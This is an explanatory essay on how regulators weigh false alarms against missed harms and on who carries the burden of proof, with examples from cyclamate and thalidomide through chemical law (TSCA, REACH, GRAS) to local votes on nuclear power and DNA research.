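Cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, was in many American diet drinks in the 1960s. Its main manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, paid for an experiment in which rats ate a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin, another sweetener. In 1969 the researchers reported bladder tumours in eight of the rats on the highest dose. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to get an equivalent dose.

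That October the government announced a ban on cyclamate. A 1958 law barred any food additive that causes cancer in animals, at any dose, so officials could not weigh the small risk from a normal diet against the benefits. The Hudson Institute considers the ban a clear mistake. The rats had eaten cyclamate in a mixture, so nobody could tell whether it had caused the tumours, and later studies failed to confirm the result. The ban cost food and drink companies an estimated $120 million, and may have deprived people with diabetes or high blood pressure of a useful product.

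Later evidence mostly supports this criticism. In 1985 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer by itself, though it was less sure whether cyclamate could strengthen the effect of other carcinogens. Scientists who fed cyclamate to monkeys for up to 24 years reported in 2000 that they had found no clear evidence that it caused cancer. The European Union and many other countries allow cyclamate within daily limits.

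The United States still bans cyclamate. When Abbott asked the Food and Drug Administration to lift the ban, the agency refused in 1980 because the company, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the sweetener was safe. That requirement kept a probably harmless product off the market. It was the opposite of Kehoe's rule, which had kept a harmful product on sale while the evidence was inconclusive.

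The two mistakes did very different amounts of harm. Drinks companies could switch to saccharin, and later to aspartame, so most customers lost little more than a taste they preferred. Nobody could take back the lead that children had already absorbed. Two examples cannot show which mistake is more common, but several researchers have tried to count cases of each.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

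The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer (edie, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*). Reports of radiation injuries appeared as early as 1896, and a clear warning about asbestos followed in 1898. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none they considered suitable.

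A second volume followed in 2013, with 750 pages and 20 new case studies, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. The volumes show how long governments can ignore good evidence and how much harm can result. They can't show how often warnings turn out to be right, because the editors mostly chose cases in which the harm had already happened.

In the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, examines 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions. It counts a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators took measures against a suspected risk and scientists had at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk. The cases divide as follows.

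| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false positives involved restrictions on a technology. American regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin because it had given rats bladder cancer, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people. The regulators also delayed approving the use of radiation to kill germs in food.

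In the other two cases, precaution meant taking extra action. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected a disease to destroy much of the maize crop, so it decided that farmers should plant more. In 1976 a new flu virus infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey and one died, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, and the flu epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but his committee never properly discussed the idea.

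Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their count doesn't establish this, because they did not compile a matching list of alleged false negatives and test each one, and the 88 cases are complaints by critics, not a random sample of regulations. Even so, nearly a third of the critics' examples were real dangers, which is embarrassing for the critics.

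The criteria also tend to keep the number of false alarms low. A suspected product counts as one only if it is, in effect, shown to be safe, and few ever are. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. If all 32 unsettled cases later proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36.

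Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes the "real" cases. He says the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts, and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that the number of false positives would stay small.

The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, complained in an article published by Cambridge Network that a paper had listed genetically modified crops and the monarch butterfly as unsettled. The group had a point about the butterfly, because field studies published in 2001 had found that pollen from the main types of modified maize posed a negligible risk to monarchs. But it also wrongly claimed that the paper treated the MMR vaccine's alleged link with autism as unsettled, when the paper had listed it as a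 scare on which regulators never acted.

### Wildavsky's scares

Aaron Wildavsky, who had argued for learning by trial and error, looked for false alarms. In *But Is It True?* (1995), he and his students at Berkeley traced well-known environmental scares back to the original studies and concluded that the evidence for most of them was weak. In 1959, for example, a government warning about traces of weedkiller ruined cranberry sales just before Thanksgiving, although only rats given large doses had developed tumours.

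Hansen and Tickner cited Wildavsky as a source for seven of the 88 cases on their list, but accepted none of the seven as a false positive. They judged five to be real risks, called the cranberry scare unsettled, and classed the apple chemical Alar as a trade-off between risks. Wildavsky was wrong to doubt global warming. He also played down acid rain, which a federal assessment later found had damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States.

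His case is stronger on Times Beach, a Missouri town that the government bought and emptied in the 1980s after finding dioxin in its roads. Vernon Houk, the federal health official who had recommended moving the residents, said in 1991 that the move had probably been unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner still count Times Beach as a real risk. Dioxin can cause cancer, but that does not show that the residents had absorbed enough to need moving.

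Wildavsky wanted evidence that people had been harmed at the doses they actually received, while Hansen and Tickner wanted evidence that they had not. Nobody has either kind of evidence for a town like Times Beach, so each side, using its own method, reaches the conclusion it expected.

### Losses that leave no record

R. L. Maynard's review of the first *Late lessons from early warnings* raised the more basic question of how anyone could identify a precaution that had proved unnecessary. Asbestos victims have medical records and lawyers. But when a company abandons a promising drug because of a worrying laboratory test, nobody learns whether it would have hurt patients, and the people it might have cured don't know that they lost anything.

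This makes false negatives easier to find than false positives, but some harms leave no identifiable victims either. Parents cannot tell that lead lowered their son's IQ by three points, and researchers could measure the damage only because blood lead levels changed in millions of people at once. Successful precautions can also look like false alarms. In 1978 American regulators required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add compounds that block the formation of carcinogens. If this prevented cancers, nobody can identify the people who would have had them.

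A fairer count would start with the warnings instead of the results. Researchers could list every chemical that a health agency flagged in a given year, such as 1975, and record what scientists now know about each one. The list would include forgotten false alarms as well as disasters, but it still couldn't measure the benefits of products that companies never developed.

### The 1945 bomb test

Some technologies expose everyone at once, so nobody can try them on a small group first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible, because the burning air would lose energy faster than the reactions produced it.

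The army and its scientists went ahead with the first test, Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945. The project was secret, so they asked no one outside it. The physicists had done the important calculations during the war, and they were right. A report by Teller and two other physicists, dated 1946, set out the calculation and found that energy losses would exceed gains even on extravagant assumptions. Häggström quotes its final sentence, which called further work "highly desirable", and criticises the project for going ahead despite this doubt, although the report is dated a year after the test.

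American weapons scientists could be wrong about similar questions. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, but its radioactive dust fell on people in New Mexico whom the army had not warned. Congress did not make them eligible for compensation until 2025.

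### Fallout

Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States continued testing in the islands until 1958. Smaller amounts of fallout from such tests reached the whole world.

According to the Hudson Institute, almost everyone in the debate accepted that each megaton of energy from nuclear fission would cause about 1,000 cases of leukaemia or bone cancer worldwide. Some called this negligible because doctors might never detect the increase. Their opponents replied that nobody would set off a bomb on an island if it would kill one person there, and asked why it was acceptable to kill people whose names nobody knew.

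A United Nations scientific committee later put the fission energy of all atmospheric tests at 189 megatons. By the old rule, that implies about 189,000 cases. The rule is crude, and modern estimates depend on how dangerous very small doses of radiation are. Like the skin cancers that Brooks discussed, the cases would be too scattered to find in medical records.

A few governments decided to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but outsiders had some influence on when the tests stopped. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Families in St Louis sent researchers their children's baby teeth, which showed rising levels of radioactive strontium. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop atmospheric testing, but France continued until 1974 and China until 1980.

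### Particle colliders

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might destroy the Earth. It would smash gold nuclei together, which some people worried could create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert everything it touched. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including one who was leading an experiment at the collider, to review the danger. They concluded that the collider was safe, and it opened in 2000.

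The main evidence that colliders were safe was that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can produce, without destroying it. This is much better evidence than a small trial could provide, but the comparison is not exact. Particles from a cosmic-ray collision usually fly away at great speed, whereas a collider could leave some of them nearly at rest. For the larger collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore studied extremely dense stars, which would stop even fast-moving black holes produced this way. They found that if such black holes were dangerous, the old stars of this kind that astronomers observe should no longer exist.

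Other physicists had calculated that the chance of a disaster at Brookhaven was below about one in 50 million. Adrian Kent replied in 2004 that this limit was not reassuring, because a risk that high would mean 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg added in 2010 that the calculation of a tiny risk could itself be wrong. If one scientific argument in 10,000 contains a mistake that invalidates it, a paper's estimate of one in a billion can't by itself justify that much confidence. The remedy is to use several independent arguments, which the CERN physicists partly did.

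CERN published its safety review of the Large Hadron Collider in June 2008, and outside scientists on its advisory committee endorsed the review. European governments had approved and paid for the collider years earlier, but nobody asked the public whether it accepted the remaining risk. Two critics sued in Hawaii to delay the collider, and others asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order. The European court refused, and CERN sent the first beam around the machine on 10 September. Later that month the judge in Hawaii dismissed the case because her court had no jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was safe.

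## Laws that reversed the burden, and what followed

Legislatures have sometimes set opposite burdens of proof for very similar products. An American company that wants to sell a new stimulant as a medicine must first show that it is safe and works. If the company sells a herb with the same effect as a dietary supplement, a 1994 law leaves the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to show that the herb is dangerous.

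Companies used the 1994 law to sell slimming pills made from ephedra, a plant that contains the stimulant ephedrine. The FDA proposed limits in 1997 but dropped most of them in 2000, after congressional auditors called its evidence weak. One manufacturer, Metabolife, told the agency in 1998 that it knew of no serious harm to any customer, then in 2002 handed over more than 13,000 complaints. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, by which time it had reports of 155 deaths.

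### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

A similar rule once applied to medicines. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour but not its safety, and the law did not require safety tests. FDA's *Milestones US Food and Drug Law History* puts the deaths at 107, many of them children. The agency could seize the medicine only because it was labelled an "elixir", which meant a solution in alcohol, but contained no alcohol. Inspectors recovered all but six of the 240 gallons.

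Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, this turned the FDA from a policing agency that confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones. But if the agency didn't respond to an application within 60 days, the drug could go on sale.

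In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that was already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, who found Merrell's evidence unconvincing. The 1938 Act let the agency refuse a drug because the maker's tests were inadequate, without proving the drug unsafe, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that Kelsey needed that proof. She kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days, as WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) explains. In May 1961 she asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. That November the German maker withdrew the drug because it was causing severe birth defects.

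Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only about 17 in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. More than 5,000 of the children were in West Germany, where companies did not need approval and pharmacists sold the pills without a prescription. An expert committee in East Germany refused the drug. Canada also reviewed medicines before sale, but its officials allowed thalidomide, so prior approval protected people only where the reviewer rejected poor evidence.

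Some of the American victims' mothers had taken free samples. Merrell had sent the samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, often without telling them that the drug was experimental. The 1938 Act allowed this as research.

### What a drug maker must show

Congress tightened the drug law in October 1962. Besides showing that a drug was safe, its maker now had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it worked. The FDA had to approve the drug before anyone could sell it, so a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had not objected. Researchers generally had to get informed consent from the people they tested drugs on, and companies had to report problems that appeared after approval.

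The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, repeats an old criticism that this law would not have kept thalidomide off the market. That is a fair criticism of the new effectiveness requirement, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. The law's rules on experimental drugs and consent were more relevant, since they addressed how thalidomide had reached American patients.

A company developing a drug today starts with laboratory and animal tests, sends the results to the FDA and waits 30 days before giving the drug to people. It usually tests the drug in a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then in a few hundred patients, and finally compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. The company must show that the drug works for a stated condition, that its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, and that the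 factory can make it consistently. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, often because they don't work. Since companies have a strong incentive to pick promising drugs, this failure rate suggests that a company's confidence in its drug is a poor substitute for a trial.

### Peltzman and the drug lag

The 1962 law also reduced the number of new drugs, and the economist Sam Peltzman was the first to estimate by how much. American companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model of the market before 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the FDA, the model predicted 41 a year.

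Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, then asked whether the missing drugs would have been worth having. If companies had been fooling doctors with worthless drugs before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. He found little sign of this, and evaluations by medical experts were consistent with his finding. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all American spending on drugs.

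Critics replied that the law could not explain the whole decline. The number of new drugs had already been falling since about 1960, and it fell in other countries too. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, regulation roughly doubled the cost of discovering a drug. A before-and-after comparison of the United States alone would suggest about a sixfold increase.

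FDA officials also argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, and that the drugs no longer being introduced were mostly minor variations on existing products. But the officials had graded the drugs' importance themselves, and some of the delays were hard to dismiss as minor. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many drugs were introduced only in Britain as only in the United States. He called this the "drug lag". The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that from 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure, while several appeared in Britain.

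The British heart drug practolol shows why deaths caused by delay are hard to count. Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. But it also damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Other beta blockers do save lives after a heart attack, and the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981. Americans escaped practolol's side effects but waited years for a good treatment.

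The lag later disappeared even though companies still bore the burden of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2010 the agency typically took 322 days to review a new drug, compared with 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. Much of the earlier delay evidently came from slow reviews, which a government can fix without letting companies sell untested drugs.

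*Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economic analysis, finds that speeding up the approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Manufacturers still tested the first two vaccines on more than 70,000 volunteers before the FDA authorised them.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress treated industrial chemicals differently. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the market without requiring tests. A company that wanted to make a new one had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days beforehand, but could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The company had to send any test results it already had, but did not have to run tests. Only about 15 per cent of notices contained health or safety data.

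The EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it. Without tests, it often could not show the risk. A company that tested a chemical and found harm was worse off than one that never tested.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how heavy its burden of proof was. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency ordered most asbestos products off the market in stages. It expected to prevent between 148 and 202 deaths over 13 years, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

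The judges accepted that asbestos could cause cancer. But the Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and they ruled that the agency had not properly considered anything milder than a ban. On the agency's figures, banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives. The judges remarked that more people would die from swallowing toothpicks over the same period. They also thought the agency had neglected the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might not stop a car as well.

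The court's objection was reasonable for those three products, because banning them would have cost far more per life saved than the ban as a whole. But the ruling required the EPA to analyse every product and every milder alternative before it could restrict a substance known to kill people. The agency did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the Act for more than 25 years.

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on the risk of each new chemical before a company may make it, and must restrict the chemical if it may pose an unreasonable risk. The agency can order tests more easily and no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. It must also review chemicals already in use, but by the end of 2024 it had finished rules for only five. One rule banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies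 still imported, though some factories got up to 12 years to stop using it.

Another of the five rules restricted methylene chloride, a solvent that has killed workers who used it to strip paint. On 15 September 2026, the appeals court that had decided the asbestos case threw the rule out, holding that the EPA had made legal errors and lacked substantial evidence. The government still has to justify restrictions on chemicals already on sale. *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (National Law Review, 2026) called the ruling the most influential decision on the Act since *Corrosion Proof Fittings*.

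Manufacturers' main complaint about the review of new chemicals is delay. The law still gives the EPA 90 days to review them, but a company can no longer go ahead when the deadline passes. SOCMA, a trade association, reports in *TSCA Section 5 Reform Critical to American Manufacturing* (2026) that more than 60 per cent of the manufacturers it surveyed had waited over a year, and that 70 per cent had cancelled projects because of delays. SOCMA was lobbying to change the law and didn't say how many companies answered, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

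House Republicans published a draft bill in January 2026 that would make it harder for the EPA to take extra time (Borst 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). A Senate committee followed in February with a narrower draft on new chemicals. More than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act (SEJ 2026, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*). Congress put the subject off until after the November elections and extended the fees that help pay for reviews, but only until 11 December (National Law Review 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both houses, which *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala 2026) calls a sea change. The House draft now seems unlikely to pass in its original form.

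### No data, no market

A former European Union rule also favoured old chemicals. From 1981 companies had to test new substances, even in quantities as small as ten kilograms a year, but they could go on selling about 100,000 existing ones without tests. By 2001 they had introduced only about 2,700 new substances, and the existing ones still made up more than 99 per cent of the tonnage on the market. The rule gave companies a reason to keep using untested old chemicals instead of developing safer ones.

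REACH, the regulation that replaced it in 2007, covers old and new substances alike. Under its "no data, no market" principle, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. More tests are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The registration deadlines for existing substances were in 2010, 2013 and 2018, with the largest quantities and some of the most dangerous substances due first.

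Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, giving European regulators information about ordinary chemicals that American regulators had little power to obtain before 2016. The European Chemicals Agency checks that a file is complete before issuing a registration number, but registration does not mean that anyone has found the substance safe. The company can then sell it, and governments must take further steps to restrict it. The agency has listed about 250 substances of very high concern, and companies need special authorisation to use some of them.

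In 2018 the agency found important safety information missing from roughly three-quarters of the files it examined closely. It chooses many files for examination because they look doubtful, so the proportion among all files is probably lower. The law originally required it to check only 5 per cent of files, and the EU raised this to 20 per cent in 2020. A company can therefore satisfy "no data, no market" for years with inadequate data. Small-volume substances need few tests, and most polymers, which include plastics, need no registration.

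The European Commission has repeatedly postponed a revision of REACH. Its scrutiny board rejected the supporting analysis in September 2025, and the Commission missed its target of publishing a proposal by the end of that year. Even under REACH, a government that wants to remove a registered chemical has to make a case against it. In 2023, five countries proposed restricting PFAS, thousands of long-lasting chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam, and regulators are still considering the proposal.

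### Food ingredients that companies clear themselves

American food law seems to reverse the burden of proof but contains a large exception. In 1958 Congress required the FDA to approve food additives before sale, but exempted ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts. People originally understood this to mean ingredients like vinegar and flour, but a company can now decide that a new ingredient qualifies and sell it without telling the FDA. Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues report in *From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) that at least 1,000 substances had reached the market this way by 2011.

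The experts are rarely independent. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices that companies had sent to the FDA by 2012. In every case, the manufacturer or its consultants had employed or chosen the person or panel that judged the ingredient. The notices were voluntary, so the study did not cover companies that chose not to show the FDA their reasoning.

Mistakes about an ingredient's safety come to light sooner when the harm is sudden and easy to trace. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, and 133 went to hospital. The maker withdrew the dish within weeks. Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were in American food for decades as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) ingredients while they contributed to heart disease. The FDA did not withdraw that status until 2015, because a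 heart attack, unlike sudden liver trouble after a meal, can't easily be traced to a particular ingredient.

On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed that companies must notify it when they decide an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) notes that this reverses the agency's long-standing position on compulsory notices. Under the proposal, companies could still sell an ingredient before and during the FDA's review, and would not have to send all the underlying data. For ingredients already on sale, they could file a short form with no safety evidence. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said that requiring approval before sale would take an act of Congress.

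The agency is accepting comments until 9 December 2026. According to Reynolds and colleagues, a final rule could not come before 2027, and companies would then have about 20 months to comply. Officials repeated at a public briefing in October that the exemption from approval would stay (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Under the proposal, the public would learn more about what is in its food, but companies would still decide for themselves whether a new ingredient is safe. Members of both parties have introduced bills that go further.

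### How much the comparison can show

The thalidomide figures are the strongest evidence here that prior approval can prevent a disaster, because the same pill was sold in some countries and not in others. But the United States had an unusually stubborn reviewer, and there is no way to know whether a more compliant one would also have kept the pill off the market.

The evidence on chemicals is much weaker. Nobody can show that REACH has made Europeans healthier, because Europeans and Americans also differ in diet, medical care and exposure to chemicals decades ago. A cancer that appears in 2026 may have started before the regulation existed. American companies that export to Europe must also meet European rules, so the two systems are not fully separate.

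Legislators also tend to reverse the burden of proof where it is easiest to meet. Drug trials work well because doctors can give a pill to half the patients and compare them with the rest, but researchers could not ethically put a suspected carcinogen in half a town's drinking water. So the success of drug approval is only limited evidence that reversing the burden would work for products that nobody can test this way.

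### What a working reversal needs

Five features affect whether reversing the burden works in practice, and these laws differ in which ones they have. Drug approval, which advocates of licensing AI models often cite, comes closest to having all five.

| | US drugs | New US chemicals | REACH | GRAS ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the product? | A drug at a stated dose for a stated condition | A substance and its foreseeable uses | A substance, by company and tonnage | An ingredient in stated foods |
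| Which tests? | Controlled trials in patients | No standard set; the EPA often relies on similar chemicals | A fixed list that grows with tonnage | The company chooses |
| Can a reviewer refuse it before sale? | Yes | Yes, or set conditions | Only if the file is incomplete | No |
| What about older products? | The FDA reviewed those introduced since 1938 | The EPA reviews a few at a time | Companies had to register them by 2018 | They stay on sale |
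| Who watches afterwards? | Companies report side effects, and the FDA can order studies | Companies report evidence of serious risk | Companies update their files | The FDA reviews selected ingredients |

A reviewer needs to know exactly what a company wants to sell. The FDA approves a particular formula made in a particular way, and a company that significantly changes either has to submit more evidence. Without this rule, a company could get approval for one product and sell another.

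Both sides also need to know in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise the reviewer can keep asking for more, as American chemical manufacturers accuse the EPA of doing, or the company can choose a test its product is sure to pass, as Ethyl could have done with leaded petrol.

A reviewer's power to refuse a product depends largely on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Kelsey had to restart the review deadline to keep thalidomide off the market. Companies have had to wait for an answer since 1962 for drugs and since 2016 for chemicals. This protects the public when the agency is overworked, but the agency's delays then hold up companies, so it needs enough reviewers to answer on time.

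Products already in use are the hardest to deal with, because people depend on them. After 1962 the FDA spent more than two decades reviewing over 3,400 drug products that it had previously cleared for safety alone, and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. If it had exempted those products, patients would have kept buying the ineffective ones, and new competitors would have had to meet a standard that the older products did not.

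Monitoring matters because even a good trial can miss a rare or slow effect. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, but Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that the older drug had protected the people taking it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a comparison with a placebo confirmed the danger. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Once Merck had met the burden of proof needed to sell the drug, the people who suspected harm had to find the evidence.

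## When communities were asked

In November 1923 voters in Cincinnati, Ohio, decided whether every car in the city should have a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Nobody had asked them before cars arrived, but the vote came before Americans had rebuilt their cities around cars.

The city had limited cars to 8 miles an hour downtown and 15 in residential areas since 1917. Drivers mostly ignored the limits, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. The historian Peter Norton reports that about 42,000 people signed the petition to require speed governors. One businessman, whose car had once hit a four-year-old boy, paid the campaign's entire cost of $1,392.66. Opponents raised $7,365.50 and bought full-page advertisements. They warned that the rule would keep out visitors whose cars had no governor,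 and pointed out that drivers could still coast downhill in neutral at any speed.

The proposal lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. If Norton's figure is right, roughly two-thirds of the people who signed the petition can't have voted for the proposal. Cars killed 103 people in Cincinnati that year and 201 in 1934. The voters had rejected only one device, though, and some may have wanted slower cars but thought governors were a bad way to slow them down. The complaint about visitors was also reasonable, since a city can't easily regulate cars that drive in from elsewhere.

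### The Cambridge citizens' board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings. It then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the types of experiment that federal guidelines treated as more dangerous, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months while a citizens' board studied the risk.

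Some people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Cambridge's city manager rejected this because he thought it would set the members against one another (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead appointed residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Cambridge Day reports that none of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and agreed on a verdict.

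The board recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines and some extra rules, which the council made law in February 1977. The city required safety training for laboratory workers, and it required the committees that oversaw laboratories to include a representative of the technicians, who would have been among the first to be infected by anything that escaped. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board in The Harvard Crimson. Wald's praise is stronger evidence that the process was fair, because he had opposed the research.

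Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits these rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge and recommends the board as a model for AI. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surely did more to attract it, but the rules evidently didn't drive companies away.

The board had a manageable question about certain experiments in one city, and the moratorium gave its members time to learn. The council could also have refused permission. But people in neighbouring Somerville, who might have caught the same germ, had no say.

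### Two countries vote on nuclear power

By 1978 Austria had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and needed only to switch it on. The government had organised public debates between experts for and against nuclear power. In a referendum that November, 50.5 per cent of voters rejected the plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some conservatives may have voted against the plant to get rid of him. He stayed in office and won the next election.

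The result was binding. Parliament soon banned nuclear power stations, and the plant never ran. Utilities built a coal-fired station nearby instead, the kind of substitution Cass Sunstein warned about. Austrians could not vote on other countries' reactors. In 2000 the Czech Republic started one at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the border, even though Austrian protesters had blocked the crossings.

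Sweden held an advisory referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Voters could choose among three options for eventually ending nuclear power, but could not vote to keep it permanently. Two of the options, which differed mainly over public ownership, would first have let the country finish and run twelve reactors. They received 18.9 and 39.1 per cent of the vote. The third would have closed the six working reactors within ten years, and received 38.7 per cent.

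Parliament then decided to close every reactor by 2010. It later dropped the deadline, and in 2010 it voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Six reactors still operate. The referendum was only advisory, which left later parliaments free to respond to new evidence but also to ignore the voters.

### A local veto over nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and few towns want it. Finland, Sweden and Canada have nevertheless found communities that agreed to take it. The United States chose Yucca Mountain in 1987 against Nevada's wishes.

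| Country | Who could refuse | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | The municipality | Eurajoki's council agreed, 20 to 7, in 2000 | The waste company dug the repository and began trial runs in 2024 |
| Sweden | The municipality, though the government can override it in some circumstances | Östhammar's council agreed, 38 to 7, in 2020 | Construction began in 2025 |
| Canada | The town and the local First Nation, under the waste organisation's own policy | Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed in 2024 | The project entered a long licensing process |
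| United States | Nevada, but Congress could override it | The governor objected in 2002 and Congress overrode him | The government spent about $15 billion and has stored no waste there |

The Swedish waste company, SKB, had first looked at two northern towns, Storuman and Malå. Their residents voted against it in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left, so Östhammar had good reason to believe it could refuse too. Because SKB could go elsewhere after a refusal, no town could demand a fortune for agreeing, whereas the owners of Calabresi and Melamed's imaginary park could.

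Swedish towns had time and money to check what SKB told them. The search for a site took nearly thirty years, and a fund that the nuclear industry pays into helped municipalities hire their own experts.

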